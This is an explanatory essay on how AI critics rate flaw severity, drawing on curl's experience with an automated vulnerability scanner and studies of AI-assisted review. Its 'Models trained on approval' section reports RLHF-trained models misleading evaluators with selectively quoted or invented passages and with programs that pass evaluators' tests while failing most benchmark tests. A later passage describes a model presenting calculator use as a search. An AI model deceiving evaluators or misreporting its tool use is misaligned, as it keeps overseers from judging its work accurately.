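Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities for free if their maintainers sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but that people had been able to review only about 6,000. Projects that join OSS Scanner get their reports sooner because nobody reviews the reports first. According to *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity.

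curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November, its maintainers received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, each with a report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low. It listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the verdicts on the 45.

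| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding that the scanner had rated medium was one of the five that the maintainers confirmed as low.

The scanner therefore correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five were vulnerabilities. It rated nothing high or critical. Most of its mistakes overstated severity by a single step, from "just a bug" to "low", but a project has to issue a CVE once a flaw is rated "low".

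The completely wrong report presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended an inferior alternative. Its patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A reproducer can't establish which of the two behaviours is safe. A judge could use one to trigger the reported behaviour, see it disappear after applying the patch, and take both results as confirmation of the report.

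In this batch, 80% of the reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference arises because the maintainers had recently raised their bar for "low" severity and now reject more problems as too far-fetched. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 45 verdicts this affected. It would explain the whole difference only if the maintainers would previously have accepted about 17 of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

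The 80% also partly reflects a strength of the scanner, since only four of these 45 reports described no real problem. When a critic reports fewer things that aren't bugs, ordinary bugs make up a larger share of its reports, even if it is no more prone to exaggerate. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but also "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

In October, Stenberg wrote that every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so the 43% doesn't measure how people do without AI either. The comparison is mostly between one automatic scanner and a mixture of other tools, often with a person deciding what to submit.

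### Why unlikely bugs reproduce perfectly

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes reports he calls "crazy combos". A program can combine libcurl's many options and call its functions in almost any order. AI models find sequences that make the library do something unexpected. Often no real program is likely to use such a sequence. In other cases the unexpected behavior happens every time, so any programmer who wrote the sequence would notice the problem immediately.

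These bugs reproduce on every run because the reproducer sets up all the conditions itself, switching on unusual options and calling functions in an unusual order. It can't show how often those conditions hold in real use.

Suppose a bug appears only when five particular options are on, and each is on in 1% of installations, independently of the others. All five would be on in one installation in ten billion, or about three of curl's thirty billion, yet the reproducer would still work every time. If the bug needed only three of the options, about 30,000 installations would be affected, so even an unlikely combination can matter in software this common. Real options also aren't independent. A single popular app that uses all five could expose millions of people, and the maintainers might never have heard of the app.

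Rarity is usually a weak defence in computer security because attackers deliberately look for rare cases. It is a stronger defence here because an attacker who controls a website can't normally choose the options in somebody else's program, so they have to find a victim whose program already uses the right combination. An attacker who can trick people into running a command of their choice could choose the options too, but the policy excludes such cases because that attacker could make people run something much worse.

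A bug report from a user proves that at least one person ran into the problem in ordinary use. When an AI critic finds a bug by searching through combinations, the report lacks that evidence. Stenberg notes that AI systems tend to find problems that no user has ever run into.

A dispute about severity can last for months after people agree on everything else. A bug in how curl checks a server's identity could appear only if the server's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, and if several other unlikely conditions also held. The maintainers fixed it on 8 December 2025 but decided not to issue a CVE. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June, and agreed with them on 24 June 2026.

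### The same scanner finds a serious flaw

Stenberg rejects the word "slop" for these reports because they are typically accurate. Invented vulnerabilities were once a serious nuisance for curl, but they have practically disappeared since spring 2026. He also praises the reproducers, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now take "a prompt or two". He says human reporters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. They too tend to overstate problems, since he has hardly ever seen a researcher understate one.

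According to Stenberg, the maintainers of curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in it between January and mid-November 2026. Luna Tong of Anthropic found one of them, CVE-2026-92392, with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September, before curl had joined the service. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the problem, which Stenberg called "awesome". The maintainers confirmed the vulnerability within hours, rated it high severity, and brought their next release forward by two weeks. curl had not published a vulnerability of that severity since October 2023.

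Even here, the grade took some judgment. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of somebody uploading a file to it. But Stenberg considers this extremely difficult and expects most attempts would only crash the program. Under curl's definitions, a "high" problem is not hard to trigger, whereas a "low" one is very hard to exploit. Taken literally, these definitions could support either grade. The maintainers gave more weight to the possible harm and used the difficulty as a reason not to choose "critical".

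A maintainer who had stopped reading AI reports because most of them were trivial would have missed this one.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

Six months before the November batch, curl's maintainers had received a similar report from Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because the documentation already described the behaviour.

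The model had rechecked each finding against the source code before recording it, but rechecking confirms only what the code does. The model did better with ordinary bugs, describing about twenty with barely any false positives.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others attributed the short list more to the state of curl than to the limits of Mythos. Few programs have been audited so often, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months.

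But serious flaws remained in curl after Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more there. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE had filed 29 reports, six of which led to CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE published the article on its own website, so it is also an advertisement. Three weeks after Stenberg's post, Anthropic's scanner found the flaw that the curl project rated high severity.

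### Why Anthropic's figures look better

Anthropic has published much higher rates of agreement with its models. In one example, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, expert contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in about 90% of 198 reports.

By May 2026, outside researchers had assessed a larger sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and the results were worse. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* reports that 90% were valid but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. So about three in ten of the valid findings were less severe than Mythos had rated them.

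The way the second sample was chosen may explain some of this drop. Suppose a model overrates some flaws and underrates just as many. Researchers who examine only the flaws it rated high or critical will see many of the overrated ones and few of the underrated ones, so the model will seem to overrate flaws in general. The 62.4% is still the more useful figure for a maintainer, who has to decide what to do with a report already marked "high".

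By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as valid, according to Anthropic (2026). This rate measures something different from curl's 11%. It includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that a project is unlikely to address, for example because they fall outside the attacks it tries to defend against. If curl's ordinary bugs also counted as valid, the November batch would score 91%, close to Anthropic's 94.2%. The firms and curl's maintainers may well agree about how often the models find something real.

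The ratings also started from different levels. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity when it sends them to the firms, while curl received mostly low ones that nobody had reviewed. A low finding is only one level above an ordinary bug, compared with four for a critical one, so even a critic that was never wrong by more than one level could mislabel many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had also already fixed most of its easy-to-find flaws, so fewer serious ones were left.

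Anthropic warns that its count of valid findings is only one indication of their impact. It considers the number of repairs more reliable, though repairs are slow to appear. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported to projects, 629 (12%) had been repaired by 2 November. Many of the others were probably still waiting for a maintainer to have time for them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the findings, almost two thirds, directly to maintainers without review by one of the firms.

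Other organisations have had mixed experiences with Mythos. The security company Tenable tested it for more than 500 hours and reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that only a fraction of the many findings were true exposures. Its experts had to check whether an attacker could reach the flawed code and whether existing defences already dealt with the problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

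Epoch AI also reports that the internet company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos combine several low-severity bugs into one serious attack. A judge who grades each bug separately could correctly call all of them minor and still miss the danger. This risk is smaller for curl because its maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, just without the alarm of a CVE.

### The cost of true but trivial reports

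Maintainers have to spend time checking even false reports, and when a report is true, they also have to fix the flaw. In spring 2026, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his working days on them. For each real vulnerability, he has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, and write an advisory, while discussing each step with the reporter and the rest of the team.

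*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that assessment alone took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. Even at four hours each, the 45 reports from November would take 180 hours to assess, more than a month of full-time work for one person. Eleven of the real problems were still unfixed when Stenberg published his results.

A reproducer saves the maintainers some work, since they need one to understand the problem and to test the repair. But AI reports are very long, often hundreds of lines, and repetitive. The suggested patches were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study the report and write the repair.

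In July 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They reviewed new features that had been waiting, filled gaps in the documentation and took some time off. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

The maintainers can't ignore every report marked "low", because some of them are right. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue one. Handling minor reports in public was meant to spread the work among more people, though Stenberg admits it doesn't reduce the total.

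A project can also tell AI critics what it doesn't consider a vulnerability. In *Not a Security Issue* (May 2026), the programmer Andrew Nesbitt described running two AI-assisted scanners on curl. Both read curl's policy and applied it to their own findings. One built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed curl, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug because only someone who already controlled the user's settings could cause it. Nesbitt saw less noise than in similar scans of projects without a written policy, but he gave no counts.

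This works best for flaws that fit a category on the list, such as small memory leaks. A list can't cover every strange combination of options, and to dismiss a flaw that depends on one, the critic would have to know how people use curl. Django, a toolkit for building websites, instead asks reporters to leave out their severity assessments so that its maintainers can make their own.

curl's maintainers had asked for the November scan because they wanted to find and fix more bugs, and it gave them 41 real ones. Stenberg nevertheless wrote that if the findings stay this trivial, it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part.

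## Do critiques lead human judges to better verdicts?

curl's maintainers could tell that most of the flaws in the November reports were minor because they know the program better than anyone. A judge who knows the work less well may see only a long list of confirmed flaws, and think worse of the work than it deserves.

AI critiques usually help people find more flaws, but finding more flaws doesn't always lead to a more accurate verdict. Suppose a judge has to choose between two programs. One has five cosmetic flaws, and the other sometimes deletes customers' data. Without help, the judge notices only the data loss and picks the program with cosmetic flaws. If a critic lists all six flaws, a judge who simply counts them will pick the program that deletes data. Researchers have measured how many flaws people find far more often than how accurate their verdicts are, because measuring accuracy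 requires knowing the right verdict.

### More flaws and lower ratings

In the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people read summaries of stories and articles and wrote down every flaw they could find. Half of the time, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help, they found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without it. Their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. They reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones.

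The lower rating doesn't show that readers' verdicts improved, because nobody had established what rating the summaries deserved. The drop from 5.6 to 4.9 may have corrected for serious flaws that readers had overlooked, but it may also have come from readers giving too much weight to the extra minor flaws or accepting false objections. The researchers had first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to asking for a verdict, but found that task harder to work with.

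To check whether readers were accepting false objections, Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. The writers then reviewed the readers' critiques. Readers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers considered 71% of the critiques written with help valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the help did not make readers noticeably more gullible.

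This is good evidence for critiques, since a judge who finds the hidden flaw in a bad summary is closer to the right verdict. But readers with help also wrote more critiques overall. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this test was bad by design, so the result doesn't show how often critiques turn people against a good one.

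### Bugs inserted on purpose

McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code in 2024. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

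Contractors answered separate questions about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained an invented bug, and they also rated how good it was overall. If a critique caught a serious bug but added a false one, the researchers could see both results instead of an average.

Their trained critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. It also produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs. The two results are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the important bug and more likely to include a spurious one. To control this, the researchers had CriticGPT write 28 versions of each critique and kept the one with the highest value of

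s + k × n

Here s is another model's prediction of how highly contractors would rate the critique, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and k is a number the researchers choose. A higher k selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues write that they don't know which balance between the two would help human judges most.

Having contractors edit CriticGPT's drafts into final critiques improved the balance between completeness and bad comments. The contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The edited critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They still had more of both than the contractors' unaided critiques, so people removed only some of the bad comments.

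The published examples also show severity inflation. CriticGPT's critique of the /safedir program flagged the unsafe path check, but it also listed opening files only for reading as a problem that could create "unintended vulnerabilities". Nobody had asked for a program that could write to files, and write access would have made it less safe.

### Why a reference bug made raters agree

Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was complete. They often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary, low-rated program was better overall. They agreed more when the program had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

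Raters who have the description can mostly just check whether a critique mentions the inserted bug. Without it, they would have to find out what is wrong with the program and decide how much each flaw matters before they could say which critique is better. Judges of real work have no such description, so they face this harder question, and the scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues also often disagreed on it.

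The agreement was useful for training. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of unaltered programs, the critics did much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent. But an inserted bug determines only one point that a good critique should make, and the critic can't learn from it how severe the program's other flaws are.

### From 6% to 24%

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

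The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% comes from a test without that filter, so the difference doesn't show that reading a critique made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second reader would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without any help. If a critic objects to 250 of the 1,000, including all 60, a reader who never saw the critiques would still mark down 60 of those 250, or 24%.

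In that extreme case, the critic would have changed nobody's opinion of any answer, but it would still be useful for showing a company which quarter of its answers to reread. The real explanation is probably a mixture of better selection, critiques that pointed out flaws readers would have missed, and some critiques that persuaded readers to be too harsh. The experiment can't separate these because it had no independent standard for answer quality.

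For programming problems, the researchers could check whether a verdict was right. They took difficult contest problems, for which a large set of tests decides whether a solution is correct, and gave contractors pairs of solutions, one that passed and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Seeing an AI critique of each solution didn't help them significantly, and the paper describes the results as "broadly negative".

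The critic was an early version, and it had one attempt at critiquing each solution. The researchers had needed many attempts to produce wrong solutions good enough to fool people, and the critic mostly failed to spot the bugs in them. A current critic that can run tests might do much better. But any wrong output makes a contest solution incorrect, so even if that critic succeeded, we would learn little about judges who have to weigh one flaw against another.

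### Models trained on approval

CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings, which raises the question of what a model learns when its raters make mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that answer questions and write programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automatic substitute for the people's ratings.

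Wen and colleagues compared human evaluators' verdicts with the known answers on two tasks, before and after training the models on three imitations of human approval. In the first task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

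| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, people's general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, although those outputs were hardly more correct than before training. In the first row, their verdicts were less accurate than random guessing. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

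The trained models often defended a wrong answer by picking passages from the text that seemed to support it, which could mislead even evaluators who looked the passages up. They also invented some passages, as the untrained models did, but more convincingly. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator had written. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

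These models were defending their own work rather than criticising someone else's, but a critic trained on approval has a similar incentive because it is rewarded when people accept its objections. If raters accept an objection as soon as they find the quoted passage, training will favour critiques that use genuine quotations to make small flaws look serious. The critic's task may even be easier, because it needs only one real flaw to exaggerate in a long program, while a model defending a wrong program has to hide every bug the evaluator might find.

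Wen and colleagues didn't test critics, and their models were small even for 2024. Encouragingly, they found that models trained on true correctness instead of approval misled evaluators far less often. Rewarding a critic for finding inserted bugs gives part of the same protection, because whoever inserted a bug knows it is there. Rewarding accurate severity ratings in the same way would require examples in which someone already knows how much each flaw matters.

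### Verdicts when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Newer studies more often compare people's verdicts with known answers, and in them AI advice tends to help or harm depending on whether it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant was right, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time, or 84% if they also saw how confident it was. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.

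The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its advice raises a judge's accuracy from 75% to 85% when it is right and lowers it from 50% to 30% when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the judge's accuracy changes by

10p − 20(1 − p)

percentage points. The judge gains 4 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but loses 2 if it is right 60% of the time. The break-even point is two thirds.

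The same critic can be above that point on one question and below it on another. The scanner that examined curl in November was usually right that something needed fixing, but usually wrong to call it a vulnerability. Trusting it completely would have greatly helped a judge decide what needed fixing, but badly misled them about which problems were vulnerabilities.

Looking for evidence doesn't necessarily protect a judge from bad advice. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched a model's answers online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with 192 people, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it, which resembles a simple form of debate between AI systems. They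 did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both people and AI working alone. They found that the assisted participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. Participants could answer the questions they knew the answers to and accept the model's answers to the rest, even if they were bad at spotting its mistakes. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

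*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In one experiment, a small model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. People solving such questions did worse than the AI, but when they judged its answers, they were right 53.1% of the time. When they judged critiques of the answers instead, this rose by about three points, to 56.3%. Most of the improvement over solving the questions themselves therefore came from checking an answer instead of producing one. Each question had one correct answer, so the judges didn't have to decide how severe a mistake was.

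In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to score a machine learning submission, a task with no single correct answer. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One submission proves little, but the narrower range is what we would expect if the critique had pulled everyone towards the same opinion, a problem the paper discusses as anchoring. If that happened, an editor who treated the four scores as independent opinions would give the critique too much weight.

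### More comments, but no more serious bugs

Code reviewers have to find the serious problems in a proposed change without being distracted by minor ones. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in twelve small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews from a GPT-4 review, a third from a complete list of the planted problems that the researchers presented as an AI review, and a third without any existing review.

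Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one. But the typical review in each group included only half of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, so the developers had added few themselves. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had pointed out. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, while developers without an AI review commented on 484.

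Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra problems from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, and the extra problems that people found unaided averaged 1.8. In one program, GPT-4 missed a line that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16, which made the output wrong. One of its low-severity comments praised the logic of another piece of code and suggested adding explanations.

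The developers who received the complete list kept nearly every planted problem, so an AI review can improve the result if it lists the right flaws. The list didn't save them time, because they had to understand and check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have written their own, so that it can't narrow their search. Today's critics find far more bugs than GPT-4 did, but they may still narrow developers' attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

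### How developers handle AI comments in 2026

Developers now receive AI comments routinely, and many find them too long and too numerous. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The table lists the share of respondents who encountered each problem at least half the time.

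| Problem with AI review comments | Respondents |
|---|---|
| They miss important issues | 54% |
| They are too wordy or complex | 53% |
| They nitpick | 42% |
| There are too many of them | 39% |
| They are inaccurate | 35% |

Most respondents (89%) checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, 56% dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. When using AI to write a review, 46% had posted only some of its comments, 39% had edited them before posting, and 23% had let it post automatically. One developer stopped a review bot from posting by itself after colleagues complained that it was "way too verbose", and now runs it privately and sifts the results. Another has the AI show its comments one at a time.

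Checking comments doesn't catch everything. One developer described AI comments that seem sensible at first but are wrong, so people change the code and introduce new problems. Of the respondents, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. These figures reflect reviewers' opinions, and a reviewer who misses a serious bug may never learn of it.

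Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied how developers responded to 54,713 AI comments in 341 open-source projects. Developers left 29% of the comments unresolved and replied to only about one in fifteen of these. In a sample of the replies, the most common reasons for not acting were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the code was intentional. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. The best predictor of action was suggested code that the developer could use directly.

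A comment that comes with a ready fix may get more attention than its severity deserves, because accepting the fix is easier than thinking about the comment. A high rate of resolved comments doesn't prove that the comments were important, because "resolved" means only that somebody marked the discussion as finished or said they had dealt with it. Even useful comments take time to deal with. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments but took longer, on average, to finish each request.

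Longer explanations can increase people's trust in an AI without making them follow its recommendations more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject real code changes with an AI's recommendation. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave review comments and also highlighted and explained the relevant lines. But they followed its recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when it gave only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have led people to question the recommendation more. If so, fuller explanations would improve verdicts when the recommendation was wrong and could harm them when it was right. However, the experiment measured how often people agreed with the AI, not whether their decisions were correct.

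## Which parts of severity can be tested?

Some parts of severity can be tested directly, which is useful because a judge who agrees with a critic about severity may share the critic's mistake. A tester can count how often people encounter a flaw, or repair it and see whether the conclusion changes. People still have to decide how bad one kind of harm is compared with another, but they can do this before they know which work the decision will favour.

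### Counting failures in real use

To measure frequency, a tester picks inputs at random from records of real use, runs the work on them and counts the failures. If 12 of 10,000 inputs fail, the true failure rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.21%. This estimate doesn't depend on how widely a critic searched, because nobody chose the inputs for failing.

Often none of the inputs fails. The rate may still be above zero, but the result puts a ceiling on it. With a failure rate of r, the chance that n random inputs all succeed is again (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

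(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about

r ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rate is therefore probably below 1% after 300 clean runs and below 0.1% after 3,000. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection match a description. It derives the same kind of bound but allows a 10% chance of error instead of 5%, which gives about 2.3/n.

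Failures can do a lot of harm even when a test correctly shows that they are rare. In the restaurant app, yen bills make up 0.5% of calls and refunds that lose a cent another 0.1%, so a random sample of 300 calls has about a 16% chance of containing neither. A tester who drew such a sample would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. But 1% of the app's million calls a year is 10,000, and if each were a yen bill with an overcharge of $660, the overcharges would total $6.6 million.

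OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of this kind for chatbots. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write its own, and counts the undesirable replies. These include "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. OpenAI compared its predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour with the rates it saw after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

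The inputs have to resemble the use the judge cares about. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. The old conversations predicted failures in ordinary chat fairly well. For six kinds of failure involving longer tasks and tools, such as lying about the use of a tool, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. People rarely gave chatbots such tasks in 2023, so a larger sample of the same conversations would have made the estimates more precise but would not have corrected these errors.

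Even a representative sample can miss rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a product then handles a billion conversations, the failure will occur about a hundred times. This matters far more if the failure is advice that could kill someone than if it is a clumsy sentence. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for rare dangers.

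Researchers can sometimes forecast failures they have not yet seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimated how likely a model was to produce a particular harmful answer to each of 100 to 1,000 queries. It then used these probabilities to forecast, with good results, how many queries in real use would be more dangerous than any in the sample. The method works only if the worst cases continue a pattern visible in the milder ones.

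*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains when a separate, rare cause of failure can defeat such a forecast. Suppose the cause affects a fraction ε of inputs, and the system is tested m times and then used N times. The forecast is at risk when mε is far below 1 but Nε is about 1 or more. If ε is one in 100,000, a thousand tests will almost certainly miss the cause, but it will affect about ten of a million uses.

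Each failure also has to be recognised, so the count is only as accurate as the test oracle used to identify failures. Even with a perfect count, the judge still has to decide whose use matters and how bad each failure is.

### Repairing the flaw

To find out whether a conclusion depends on a flaw, someone can repair only that flaw and compare the results. If the restaurant app's owner reran last year's log with the yen bug repaired, the total charged would fall by 495 million yen, while repairing the refund bug would change the total by 10 dollars.

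For a scientific paper, the repair is usually a reanalysis. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares essays by students with essays by four language models, using a Korean writing rubric (a list of scoring criteria). A critic could object that the rubric's weights are arbitrary. The researchers recalculated the scores twice, first weighting all 16 criteria equally and then weighting the rubric's broader dimensions equally. The models still outscored the students both times, but the second change reversed the order of two models, Solar and Llama 3.1. The researchers also deleted every possible pair of one student essay and one model essay in turn, and no deletion closed the gap.

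The objection about weights is therefore minor if the claim is that the models outscored the students, but serious if the claim is that one of those two models writes better than the other. These reanalyses can't show whether the rubric rewards good writing, because they all use the same ratings.

A repair test needs a trusted measure of the result. The app has a total to recompute, but a translation does not. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, built a repair test for translations anyway, with a language model as the measure:

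1. The model lists the errors it sees in a translation.
2. It corrects each error separately, which produces one new version per error.
3. It compares each new version with the original and discards every error whose correction did not improve the text.

The researchers tried this with eight models on human-annotated translations. The models had labelled most of the discarded errors minor. For all eight models, scores based on the remaining errors matched human scores for individual passages better than before, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Discarding errors at random made the match worse, so the improvement did not come merely from reporting fewer errors. But the filter left many doubtful objections, since human annotators had marked only 10% to 21% of the words that the models still flagged.

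The comparison in the third step is the weak point because the same model finds the error, repairs it and judges whether the repair helped. A model that is wrong about a word can therefore confirm its own false objection. Lu and colleagues checked these judgments against a separate automatic measure of translation quality. Depending on the model, between 57% and 80% of the repairs judged to be improvements also scored higher on that measure.

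The test also shows only whether the text got better, and even correcting a typo makes a text better. To separate nitpicks from serious errors, a judge needs to know how much the text improved and how much improvement is enough to matter.

Repairing flaws one at a time can hide a serious problem. Suppose a paper concludes that a chemical is dangerous because two independent measurements exceed the safe limit, and either would be enough. If both instruments were faulty and the true level is safe, repairing only one doesn't change the conclusion, because the other measurement still exceeds the limit. The conclusion changes only when both are repaired.

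### Agreeing on a scale in advance

Counting and repairing can't show how many delayed refunds are as bad as one leaked medical bill. People have to judge that. But if they set a scale or weights in advance, a critic can't exaggerate the severity of whatever it finds, and authors can't lower the standard after hearing the objection.

Translation researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks each error and grades its severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Lu and colleagues used a version that gives 25 penalty points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

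In the earlier example, one program has five cosmetic flaws and the other sometimes deletes customers' data. Under the MQM weights, the first loses 5 points and the second loses 25 if the annotator grades the data loss as critical, so the first correctly scores better. But if the annotator grades the data loss as major, both programs lose 5 points and get the same score.

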